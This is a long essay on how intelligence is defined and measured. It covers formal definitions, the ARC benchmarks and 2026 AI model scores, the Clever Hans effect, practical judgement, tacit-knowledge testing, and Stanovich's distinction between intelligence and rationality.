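- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
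- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which always lies between 0 and 1.

A small example shows how exploring affects an agent's total reward. An environment has two levers and allows a hundred presses. One lever gives a reward of 0.01 per press and the other gives nothing. The left lever gives the reward in one version of the environment and the right lever does in the other, and the two versions have equal weight. An agent that always presses left collects 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. An agent that tries the left lever and switches if it gets nothing collects 1 and 0.99. An agent so curious that it keeps alternating between the levers collects 0.50 in each, for the same total as the agent that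 never explored.

So an agent gains from exploring only when what it finds out leads to more reward. That is a reason to give a lower score to an agent that answers questions but never asks any, since nobody sets it a problem in these environments and it has to discover what brings reward. But if an agent worked out how the levers were made, and this never affected its reward, its score would not rise. People who think curiosity is a mark of intelligence in itself will object that this values curiosity only for the reward it brings.

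The weights are controversial. Legg and Hutter defend them with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. It is hard to see why success in a simple world should count for so much more if the worlds we care about are complicated. The length of the shortest program, K, also depends on the programming language, so two researchers using different languages may rank the same agents differently. No procedure can calculate K exactly in every case, and Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a working test from the definition.

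The formula covers the widest possible range of problems, but it does not answer Block's argument. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, whatever goes on inside them. The total reward in each environment has a limit, so little remains to earn after some very distant time. A table of the best action after every history up to then would therefore score almost as high as an agent that worked the actions out.

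### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet argues that measuring skill is the wrong way to measure intelligence, because skill is "merely the crystallized output of the process of intelligence". Anyone who knows the task in advance can give a system as much skill as they like, either by building in the necessary knowledge or by training it on unlimited examples. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already encountered.

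Suppose two chess programs start with the same built-in knowledge and end up equally strong, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. Legg and Hutter's formula would give them the same credit for the chess they now play. Chollet would call the one that needed a thousand games more intelligent. Block's machine would rank lowest by his standard, because its makers have already dealt with every remark it meets. Chollet can exclude it without a theory of richness, by asking how much the system started with and how much it improved from there.

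Chollet rejects the idea of a single scale for all possible minds. Human bodies are adaptable enough to climb Everest and play basketball, but useless in most of the universe, and he thinks human minds are similar. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a simple mechanical rule at finding the longest route. He concludes that we can only measure intelligence relative to some range of tasks, and that for now the range should be the tasks that people can do.

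*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word in everyday use. The doubt seems justified. If we ranked people only by how efficiently they learn, a surgeon who learned slowly and now has superb judgement would rank below a quick student who has not yet learned anything. That ranking is reasonable as a measure of promise, but it is odd to call the surgeon less intelligent.

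### The ARC tests in late 2026

Chollet built a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that blue shapes drop until they rest on a red line. To compare people and machines fairly, the puzzles use no words or arrows and require only knowledge that Chollet thinks humans are born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

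The foundation that now runs the tests, ARC Prize, has since released two harder versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest, a set of turn-based games with no instructions, in which the player must explore, guess the goal and plan. Members of the public can solve all of them. Early in 2026 the leading AI models could solve almost none, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported scores below 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By November ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original puzzles, 95.8% on the second version and 100% on the games.

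The results on the games depend heavily on how ARC Prize runs the test. In its standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other setup, which uses features that the model's maker designed, the model also keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard scores in the table, except GPT-6's, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Maker's setup |
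|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The models don't win by trying everything, either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's setup, needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Smaller systems have also improved. In ARC Prize's yearly contest, where entries run offline on limited hardware, the best score on the harder puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that plays the games by testing guesses in short bursts of moves and keeping files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out.

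ARC Prize does not call any of this general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the foundation is preparing a fourth version for early 2027 that will require new ideas. Counting actions measures how much experience a model needed inside the game, but not how much it had before it started, and these models have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The test controls for that indirectly, by using new games that assume little knowledge, but it does not divide skill by the experience and knowledge used to acquire it, as Chollet's definition would require. Still, a model that works out an unfamiliar game in half the usual number of moves is doing something very different from looking up a reply.

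### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission that included a circus owner found no trickery, and Hans could often answer when von Osten was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under different conditions. In one test, two people each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that nobody present knew the sum, and Hans was almost always wrong. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and that their heads moved up a little when Hans reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the movement. The questioners did not know they were doing it, and Pfungst found it hard to stop even after he knew about it.

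Hans gave thousands of right answers, but they were weak evidence that he could do arithmetic, because a horse that read people's movements would have given the same ones. A right answer is evidence of an ability only to the extent that someone without the ability would be less likely to give it. A few sums whose answers nobody present knew were enough to settle the question, and no number of further sums from questioners who knew the answers would have helped.

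The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the horse as a warning about AI. In the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machines' mental abilities, and calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain how they arrived at an answer either. We usually skip this step with people. If a pupil gets ten long divisions right, we assume she can do long division, because we know roughly how pupils get such sums right and how they are likely to cheat. We know much less about how an unfamiliar kind of mind might get the same answers.

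*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal co-written by Legg, considers only what a system can accomplish, not the mechanism behind it. But it calls for private tasks in a variety of formats, because we learn little when a system repeats solutions it has already seen. This is Pfungst's method, and using it doesn't require accepting Block's view of what intelligence is.

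Wrong answers can mislead too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly on the benchmark's games until the company let it keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. A tester who saw only the low score would have underestimated the model, just as Binet's examiners might have underestimated a bright child who could not hear the questions.

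Block's machine is the one case that Pfungst's method could not expose, because it has a sensible reply to every variation a tester could try within the hour. But it would have to store more conversations than the universe has room for. A shortcut that a real horse, pupil or computer could use has to be far smaller, so it will fail on some questions, and a tester who keeps changing the questions has a fair chance of finding them.

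## Practical judgement when the problem is not set out

Practical judgement is deciding well in a particular situation where nobody has supplied the goal, the relevant facts or the options in advance. Much of life is like this, whereas in a test, even one whose questions keep changing, the tester decides what the questions are. A woman whose father has started to fall, for example, has to define the problem herself and act before she is sure she has it right. Neither good nor bad luck changes how well she judged. If she moves her father to a safe ground-floor flat and a neighbour's burst pipe floods it, she still judged well.

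### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts practical judgement with geometry. He says we deliberate about things we could do differently, not about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, because that could not be otherwise. The philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable and difficult things, he writes, but people denied that they had practical wisdom because they seemed not to know what was good for themselves. The statesman Pericles had it because he could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

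Aristotle also separates practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. Suppose a confidence trickster spends a year winning a widow's trust and then takes her savings. His planning was faultless, so he is clever, but by Aristotle's standard he lacks excellence in deliberation because he has gained "a great evil" for himself. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal, and Aristotle thinks wickedness deceives people about which goals are good. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

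Psychologists who study practical judgement drop that last condition, and it would be odd to call the trickster a poor judge of people. But part of Aristotle's point doesn't depend on morality. Cleverness starts from a goal, and the woman with the elderly father doesn't have one yet. If she settles on the first one she thinks of, his safety, she may use her cleverness to find the best care home in the county for a man who would rather risk a fall than leave his garden.

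Two of Aristotle's other remarks distinguish practical wisdom from success on tests. He thought that a young man could be an excellent mathematician but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will help a patient less than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. He also thought that good deliberation requires more than reaching the right result. Someone who takes far too long has not deliberated well, and neither has someone who does the right thing because of a false belief, which an examiner who sees only the final answer will miss.

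### Why rules are not enough

The person who knows about light meat has a correct rule and can't apply it. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that more rules could not fully make up for this inability. Suppose a young doctor has learned to give antibiotics at once if a child may have meningitis, and she has to decide whether the rule applies to a feverish child. Her teacher can add that fever with a stiff neck is a warning sign, but then she has to decide whether this child's neck is stiff or only sore from a bad night's sleep. The teacher can add a rule about stiffness, but she will have to apply that one too. However many rules she learns, at some point she has to see for herself that a case fits one.

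Kant called this power judgement and held that people can practise it but nobody can teach it as a set of rules. A doctor, a judge or a politician may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, either because he lacks natural judgement or because he has seen too few examples. Kant thought that a lack of judgement is what we ordinarily call stupidity and that it has no cure.

Ryle's argument about the cook and the salt is similar, but it concerns whether she must consult a rule before she acts. Kant's argument applies even to someone who has the right rule in front of her, but it doesn't prove that judgement is a separate talent from the one that tests measure, because tests require judgement too. A pupil has to see, for example, that a word problem calls for division. But whoever wrote the problem has usually taken out the facts that don't matter, so the pupil has less to judge.

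### An exam question and a patient

In 1976 the psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote that the problems set by schools and intelligence tests are formulated by other people, come with all the information needed, are cut off from ordinary experience, and are often of little interest in themselves. Sternberg and the psychologist Richard Wagner added that these problems are well defined, with one correct answer and usually one method of finding it. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) contrasts these features with those of practical problems.

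A medical exam might describe a 58-year-old woman who has been tired for three months and has a low red blood cell count and low iron stores, then ask for the diagnosis. Here is the same woman as an exam question and as a patient.

| Feature of academic problems | The exam question | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| Formulated by others | The examiner asks for a diagnosis | She complains of sleeping badly, and the doctor has to notice that she is pale |
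| Complete information | The blood results are on the page | There are no results until the doctor decides what to test |
| Cut off from ordinary experience | She is a paragraph | She looks after a husband with dementia and can't easily leave him |
| Little interest in itself | The candidate wants the mark | The doctor has known her for ten years |
| Well defined | Name the disease | The doctor could aim to restore her iron, find out why it is low, or get her some rest |
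| One correct answer | Iron-deficiency anaemia | Several reasonable plans, each with drawbacks |
| One method | Match the results to a textbook pattern | Examine her, order tests, refer her, or ask about her life at home |

The exam answer is also correct for the patient, but a doctor who stops there may do her serious harm. In a 58-year-old, low iron can come from a slowly bleeding bowel cancer, and iron tablets would hide that warning sign by improving her blood. A camera examination of the bowel would show whether she has cancer, but it takes most of a day, and she will refuse it unless somebody sits with her husband. To make a good decision, the doctor therefore also has to ask about her husband, which no textbook pattern for anaemia includes.

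The seven features come in degrees and don't always occur together. A crossword has one correct solution, set by someone else, yet people do it for pleasure. A general planning a retreat is in a situation far from ordinary life but still needs practical judgement. The features that matter most here are whether someone else has formulated the problem, defined the goal and supplied the facts.

Some well-known studies that Hedlund and colleagues cite used problems with one right answer. Grocery shoppers who could work out which item was the best value did less well on a written arithmetic test. Among racetrack gamblers, the ability to predict the final odds on a horse by a complicated mental calculation was unrelated to IQ. These studies show that people can reason much better about familiar things than a test would suggest, but not how well they handle a problem that nobody has defined.

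### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

The patient's doctor also lacks a reliable figure for the chance of each outcome, which an exam candidate may have. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the chances are known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what fraction will, and he adds the loss to his price. Under uncertainty, there is no group of similar cases to count. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory for a product nobody has sold before can only form an estimate.

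In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage gave an example of a fully specified decision. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Suppose she gives an omelette one point per egg and subtracts half a point for washing a saucer.

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
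|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 0 |
| Break into saucer | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 |

If the chance that the egg is rotten is 20%, using the bowl is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on average, using the saucer is worth 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3, and throwing the egg away is worth 5. The saucer is best when the chance is between 10% and 50%. Below 10% she should use the bowl, and above 50% she should throw the egg away.

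Knight would ask where the 20% came from. Savage answered that anyone whose choices are consistent acts as if she had put a number on the chance, whether or not she has records to base it on. The cook often doesn't need an exact number. If she can say only that the egg is more likely good than rotten, but that the risk is well over one in ten, she should use the saucer.

Savage called such a situation a small world, one in which the decision-maker has listed all the relevant states and outcomes beforehand. He didn't think people could treat their whole lives this way, and said that even planning a picnic or playing chess was beyond us. The rules of chess fix every possible move, but there are far too many games to go through, whereas nobody has a list of everything that might matter to a picnic. Likewise, the cook's guest may be allergic to eggs, in which case no row of the table gives her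 a good option.

A structured test is a small world. The possible states are the different answers that the examiner might accept, the acts are the answers a candidate can give, and the outcomes are the marks gained or lost. Suppose each question has five options, with one mark for a right answer and a quarter of a mark off for a wrong one. A blind guess is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 on average. A candidate who can rule out one option should guess, because that raises the average to about 0.06. She never has to wonder whether the true answer is a sixth option, or whether these are the right questions to work on. Making the questions harder doesn't change this. An answerer who never asks questions could solve every problem of this kind, but someone else would have to set out the states, acts and outcomes first.

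### How psychologists tested tacit knowledge

Sternberg and Wagner called the ability to deal with practical problems practical intelligence, and tried to measure it through what they called tacit knowledge. According to Hedlund and colleagues, people pick up tacit knowledge with little help from others, it is knowledge of what to do in a certain kind of situation, and it helps them towards their own goals. For example, a US Army company commander with a meddling superior learned to take him only the problems he couldn't solve himself. He hadn't read this in a manual but had seen another commander lose his post after constantly bringing up routine matters.

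To build a test, the researchers collected incidents from which people in a job had learned something important that no school or manual had taught them. They wrote up each incident as a short problem with several possible responses, and candidates rated how good each response was. The researchers then compared the ratings with a standard, usually expert opinion.

Suppose a manager has two subordinates who are quarrelling, and experts rate three possible responses on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average ratings are 8 for seeing the two separately, 4 for a joint meeting and 2 for transferring one of them. One simple way to score a candidate is to add up the squared differences between his ratings and the experts' averages, so a lower total is better. A candidate who answers 7, 4 and 3 scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, while one who answers 5, 8 and 2 scores 9 + 16 + 0 = 25.

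Scores on these tests had little to do with IQ. According to Hedlund and colleagues, they did not correlate reliably with verbal reasoning among undergraduates, managers or salespeople. Among US Air Force recruits, they were almost unrelated to four parts of the armed forces' entrance battery. In studies of army officers and of students, the correlation reached .25. But people with higher scores tended to do better at work. Managers earned more, bank managers got better ratings, salespeople sold more, and academic psychologists published more and were cited more often. In a simulated management exercise, the scores explained 32% of the variation in executives' performance beyond what an IQ test explained. For army officers' leadership, they added only 4 to 6%, about what a test unrelated to IQ would add if it correlated with leadership at .20 to .25.

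A tacit-knowledge test is itself a structured test, because someone else has described the situation and listed the responses, so it can't show whether a manager would have noticed the quarrel. Its standard is also agreement with experts, so a candidate whose judgement is better than theirs loses marks. Warne (2025), in *Is Practical Intelligence a Real Ability Separate from General Intelligence?*, gives an awkward example from the Kenyan test of herbal medicines. Children read about a crying baby with a stomach ache and chose a cause. The researchers accepted rotten food, worms, the evil eye or a broken food taboo, and rejected only mosquito bites. Knowing that your neighbours blame the evil eye is useful for living among them, but it doesn't help to cure the baby.

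A later kind of test comes closer to practical judgement, although the people taking it still know that there is a problem to find. For the University of Michigan's business school, the researchers gave more than 800 new students case problems with a page or two of background and a pile of memos, reports and emails. The students had to say what they thought the main problem was, which information they had relied on and what they would do. In the first results, their scores improved predictions of both grades and performance on a consulting project beyond those based on the standard admissions test and earlier grades, and did so more than the tacit-knowledge questions.

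### The dispute with Gottfredson

In a book published in 2000, Sternberg and his colleagues argued that practical intelligence is distinct from *g* and predicts success at least as well. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson replied in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003) that the evidence "collapses" under close examination. She argued that the claim depended on a small set of poorly documented studies in five occupations, on selective reporting, and on ignoring a great deal of evidence for *g*. Whatever those studies found, there were too few of them to overturn the case for *g*.

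Warne, whose chapter appears on the website of a company that makes an IQ test, explains the problem with the samples. One early study compared tacit knowledge with verbal ability in two groups of students at an elite college. The groups averaged 45 and 46 out of 50 on the verbal test, which left hardly any room for students' scores to differ. If the true correlation in the general population were .50 and the students' scores were only 40% as spread out as the population's, the correlation among the students would be about .22, which is hard to tell from zero in a small sample.

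The Air Force recruits are a broader group, but most had never managed anybody, so a test of managers' know-how may have measured very little in them. If so, its scores would be unrelated to anything, including IQ.

Warne also objects that the researchers designed each test to predict success in a specific job, whereas nobody designs IQ tests to predict sales. This is a fair objection to the claim that practical intelligence predicts success better than *g*, but it does less to weaken the claim that the tests are worth using, since an employer wants to predict success in a particular job. When Warne reanalysed several of Sternberg's later data sets, the practical tests often shared a general factor with the other tests instead of forming a separate one.

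*Our research program validating the triarchic theory of successful intelligence* (Sternberg, 2003), a reply to Gottfredson, presents the disputed studies as part of a larger programme. According to the theory, success depends on analytical, creative and practical abilities. Sternberg argues that his opponents favour people who are strong in memory and analysis. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko, Sternberg and others accept that conventional tests predict performance to some degree in many situations, and they do not want tests of practical intelligence to replace them. On the question of independence, Hedlund and colleagues answer that a correlation of .25 leaves most of the variation unshared, and that other researchers found similar results with bank managers and federal investigators.

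Sternberg (1995) also points out, in *Testing Common-Sense*, that even on generous estimates IQ leaves about three quarters of the variation in job performance unexplained. On the lower estimates that Sackett and his colleagues now defend, it leaves nine tenths or more. This supports Sternberg's side less than it seems to, because the unexplained variation includes the effects of luck, effort, health and supervisors' careless ratings, and we can't tell from its size how much of it is practical intelligence.

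Researchers have since reported links between tacit knowledge and success in more fields. *Practical Intelligence* (2019), a handbook chapter, lists primary teaching, information technology and policing among them. The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015) reports that tests of judgement in described situations predict many kinds of performance well, but that measures of practical intelligence tend not to be useful where they duplicate cognitive tests. The evidence supports the claim that tests of know-how for a particular job can predict success in it and add something to what IQ predicts, but not that there is one general practical intelligence as powerful as *g*. The tests have also provided little evidence about people's ability to find a problem that has not been set out for them.

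### General ability plus experience

Practical judgement may be only general ability (*g*) plus experience. On this view, a bright person learns quickly from what happens to her, and after ten years in a job she knows its unwritten rules. Her tacit knowledge would then not require a second kind of intelligence to explain it.

Some familiar evidence fits both accounts. Bet On It's *Age and Common Sense* quotes a study in which 76% of people over 65 believed their ability to think and solve problems had grown with age, although scores on mental tests usually peak much earlier. If they were right, their practical ability may be separate from *g*, or experience may have more than made up for a decline in *g*. Data on time in a job also do little to distinguish the accounts. In two of the studies that Hedlund and colleagues review, people who had spent longer in a job or organisation scored worse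 on tacit knowledge, while people in higher positions scored better. Time alone is not enough, but those who rise may have learned more because they had more general ability.

Spearman's method gives a better test. If tacit knowledge in two unrelated jobs has nothing in common except *g*, the correlation between the two should be the product of their correlations with *g*. If those correlations are both .25, the product is about .06, and if they are both .50, it is .25. In 1987, Wagner gave undergraduates tests of tacit knowledge for business management and academic psychology and found a correlation of .58 between them. The students had worked in neither field, so shared job experience can't explain it.

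This is the best result for Sternberg's side, but the two tests had the same format. Someone who avoids extreme ratings will come closer to the experts' average on any test of this kind, whatever its subject.

A stronger study would follow people of widely varying ability as they move from one line of work to an unrelated one, and measure their judgement in each with a different kind of task. If those who had mastered the unwritten rules of the old job also mastered those of the new one faster than others with the same *g*, personality and time in the post, that would be good evidence for a separate general ability. If they did not, practical intelligence would be a name for many separate sets of job-specific knowledge. Warne says that Sternberg has never shown this kind of transfer, and reports Gottfredson's complaint that the theory is treated as supported whether the ability turns out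 to be general or tied to one job. Deciding in advance which result would refute the theory would meet that complaint.

Brain injury also provides evidence against the view that practical judgement is just general ability plus experience. In 1985 the neuropsychologist Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had been a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour and part of his frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and he kept his memory and professional knowledge. But he went bankrupt in a business venture that others had warned him against, lost a series of jobs, and could take hours to choose a restaurant.

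One patient can't settle the matter. Damasio came to think that EVR had lost the emotional signals that steer people away from bad options, and some would not count those signals as part of intelligence. Later researchers described awkward social situations to EVR and asked what a person might do, and his answers were normal. A written test of tacit knowledge would therefore probably have missed his problem.

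## Intelligence and rationality

After his operation, the accountant EVR still had a high IQ but could hardly run his own life. In his book *Blink*, Malcolm Gladwell described patients with similar brain damage as perfectly rational people who lack judgement. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, replies in Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009) that someone who lacks judgement cannot be rational. On his view, patients like EVR keep their intelligence but lose their rationality.

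Stanovich wants to keep the word "intelligence" for what IQ tests measure and to call the abilities they leave out rationality. He divides rationality into two kinds. Instrumental rationality is acting to get what you most want with the means you have, and epistemic rationality is holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Someone who does very well on an IQ test might still lack both. Suppose he wants a safe retirement but puts all his savings into a company his brother-in-law recommends. His choice is instrumentally irrational because the investment doesn't suit his goal, and his belief that the shares will rise is epistemically irrational if he has no good reason for it.

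In *What intelligence tests miss* (2014), Stanovich and West point out that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman won a Nobel Prize for research on errors of this sort. They find it strange that common IQ tests don't directly assess whether people avoid these errors, since most people think IQ tests measure good thinking.

### The algorithmic mind and the reflective mind

Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The choices are yes, no and "cannot be determined". More than 80% of people choose the last one, according to Stanovich's *Rational and Irrational Thought* in Scientific American, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

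Most people can work this out if "cannot be determined" is not among the choices, because they then realise they have to consider both possibilities. So they can do the reasoning, but they don't start it on their own. Stanovich explains this by dividing the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind produces quick, effortless responses, such as the feeling that we don't know enough about Anne. The algorithmic mind does the deliberate reasoning, and IQ tests measure how powerful it is. The reflective mind controls whether we stop and think, what we think about, and how much evidence we require before settling on an answer.

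People taking an IQ test know that they have a problem to solve and should do their best, so their scores reveal little about the reflective mind. In the same way, a woman's time over 100 metres doesn't show whether she would run for a bus. The answerer that never asks questions has an excellent algorithmic mind, but it relies on other people to do the reflective thinking.

People who stop and think can also go wrong because they have never learned the right method. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain virus, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a person picked at random tests positive, the most common estimate of the chance that he has the virus is 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, or one in 51, because of 1,000 people, one will have the virus and test positive, and about 50 healthy people will test positive too. Stanovich uses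 the psychologist David Perkins's word "mindware" for the rules and knowledge that such problems require. Some mindware, such as a belief in astrology, makes people's thinking worse.

In 1993 Stanovich coined "dysrationalia", modeled on "dyslexia", for "the inability to think and behave rationally despite having adequate intelligence". In Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, he says he wanted to show other psychologists that they had ignored differences between people in rationality. The word makes sense only if intelligence and rationality are separate, because nobody could have dysrationalia if being intelligent included being rational.

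But clever people don't always need to stop and think. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people with higher test scores were more likely to get reasoning problems right on their first, intuitive response. Practice may have made the correct method automatic for them. So a right answer to one of these problems may come from any of the three parts of the mind.

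### Myside bias

Stanovich's best evidence that intelligence is separate from rationality comes from research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes or wants to be true. He and his colleague Richard West told one group of Americans that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash, and that the US government was considering a ban. Of this group, 78.4% thought the United States should ban sales of the car, and 73.7% wanted it off American streets. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the car it actually described, and were told that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51.4% thought Germany should ban sales, and 39.2% wanted the car off German streets.

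Each person read only one version, so the researchers could not score individuals for bias. Instead, they compared the gap between the two groups among people above the median in ability with the gap among people below it. The more able people were just as biased. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reports similar results from several other kinds of experiment. One covered fifteen opinions on which people's circumstances seemed to affect their judgement. For example, smokers were less ready to admit that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was not smaller in the more able half for any of the fifteen opinions.

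Ability does help when the instructions tell people to set their beliefs aside. In another task, people are told to assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then asked whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. The correct answer is yes, and people with higher test scores are better at resisting the temptation to say no. Nobody told the people judging the cars to be fair. This difference fits Stanovich's theory, in which a powerful algorithmic mind is useful only to someone who has noticed that there is something to work out.

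Most participants in these studies were university students, and universities select people partly by tests that resemble IQ tests. Like the employees in the studies of job performance, students therefore differ less in ability than the public does, which could hide a real correlation. If their ability scores were 60% as spread out as the public's, a true correlation of .15 would shrink to .09, which is hard to tell from zero. The results rule out a strong link between ability and myside bias but not a weak one. The researchers acknowledge the problem but answer that several of their correlations were literally zero.

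A more serious difficulty is that myside bias may not be a stable trait. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that people who show strong myside bias on one subject are not especially likely to show it on another. The strength of the bias seems to depend more on the belief than on the person. Intelligence can correlate with a difference between people only if that difference is fairly stable. So if myside bias is mostly a feature of particular beliefs, its near-zero correlation with intelligence doesn't show that people have a trait of fair-mindedness that the tests miss.

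Stanovich and Toplak also doubt that myside bias is always irrational. A doctor who knows of fifty sound trials showing that a vaccine works is right to look harder for mistakes in a new trial that finds it useless. The people who judged the cars this way are harder to defend, because both groups read the same safety figures, but some of them may have thought that Germany should decide what to allow on its own roads.

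### How strongly rationality goes with intelligence

Stanovich and Toplak write that almost every bias in their early studies correlated with intelligence, with myside bias an exception. Stanovich and West put the correlations for problems about probability and scientific reasoning at roughly .20 to .35. Even at .35, intelligence accounts for only about 12% of the differences in how people perform on these problems. Stanovich and West conclude that a high IQ is little protection against irrational thinking.

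In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a prototype test of rationality, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. Its twenty subtests cover topics including reasoning about probability, overconfidence, myside bias and belief in conspiracy theories. Four questionnaires about people's thinking habits accompany the test but don't count towards the total score.

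Ritchie (2017), reviewing *The Rationality Quotient*, noticed that the book's own data seemed to undermine its argument. The total CART score correlated at .695 with a short set of verbal tests of the kind used to measure intelligence, so those tests accounted for 48% of the variance in rationality scores. Ritchie expects that a fuller IQ test would have accounted for more. He warns against the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names.

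Stanovich's correlations of .20 to .35 and Ritchie's .695 are less contradictory than they look, because the total score on any set of mental tests correlates with ability more strongly than a typical subtest does. The CART's reported reliability, an index of how consistently its subtests rank people, is .86. If the subtests counted equally, an average correlation of about .36 between each subtest and ability would produce a correlation of .69 for the total. IQ therefore predicts fairly well how many of twenty traps a person will avoid, even though it is a poor guide to whether she will fall for a particular one.

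Ritchie also asks whether the CART predicts anything in people's lives that an IQ test doesn't, which its makers say was not their concern. In Visser's second *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2016), Stanovich compares rationality to driving skill. Braking, cornering and knowing the rules of the road are all part of driving well if each affects how many accidents people have, even if drivers who are good at one aren't good at the others. He doesn't expect the CART's twenty subtests to share a strong general factor, and the single best summary of them accounts for only 30.7% of the variation in people's scores.

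The comparison is a good answer to the objection that rationality must be a single factor to be real. It doesn't answer Ritchie, because the evidence that braking matters comes from accidents, and a rationality test needs similar evidence from people's lives. Burgoyne and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind for a different test, which measures decision-making. People with low scores had more bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers allowed for their ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

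Burgoyne and colleagues' own study avoids some of the weaknesses of the student samples. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had never been to college. They estimated what ten tests of mental ability had in common and did the same for three reasoning tests, a method that removes much of the random error in single tests. The two estimates correlated at .54. A model that treated intelligence and rationality as the same thing fitted the data much worse, and the reasoning tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the effect of general ability.

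That result supports Stanovich, but the reasoning tests were a narrow selection that mostly measured how well people handle probabilities. The researchers say that similar question formats may have made the tests look more alike than they are. They also left out a fourth test, in which people estimated probabilities much as in the virus problem, because people who did better on the other tests did worse on it. That makes a single underlying rationality hard to believe in, since the omitted test is a standard measure of rationality.

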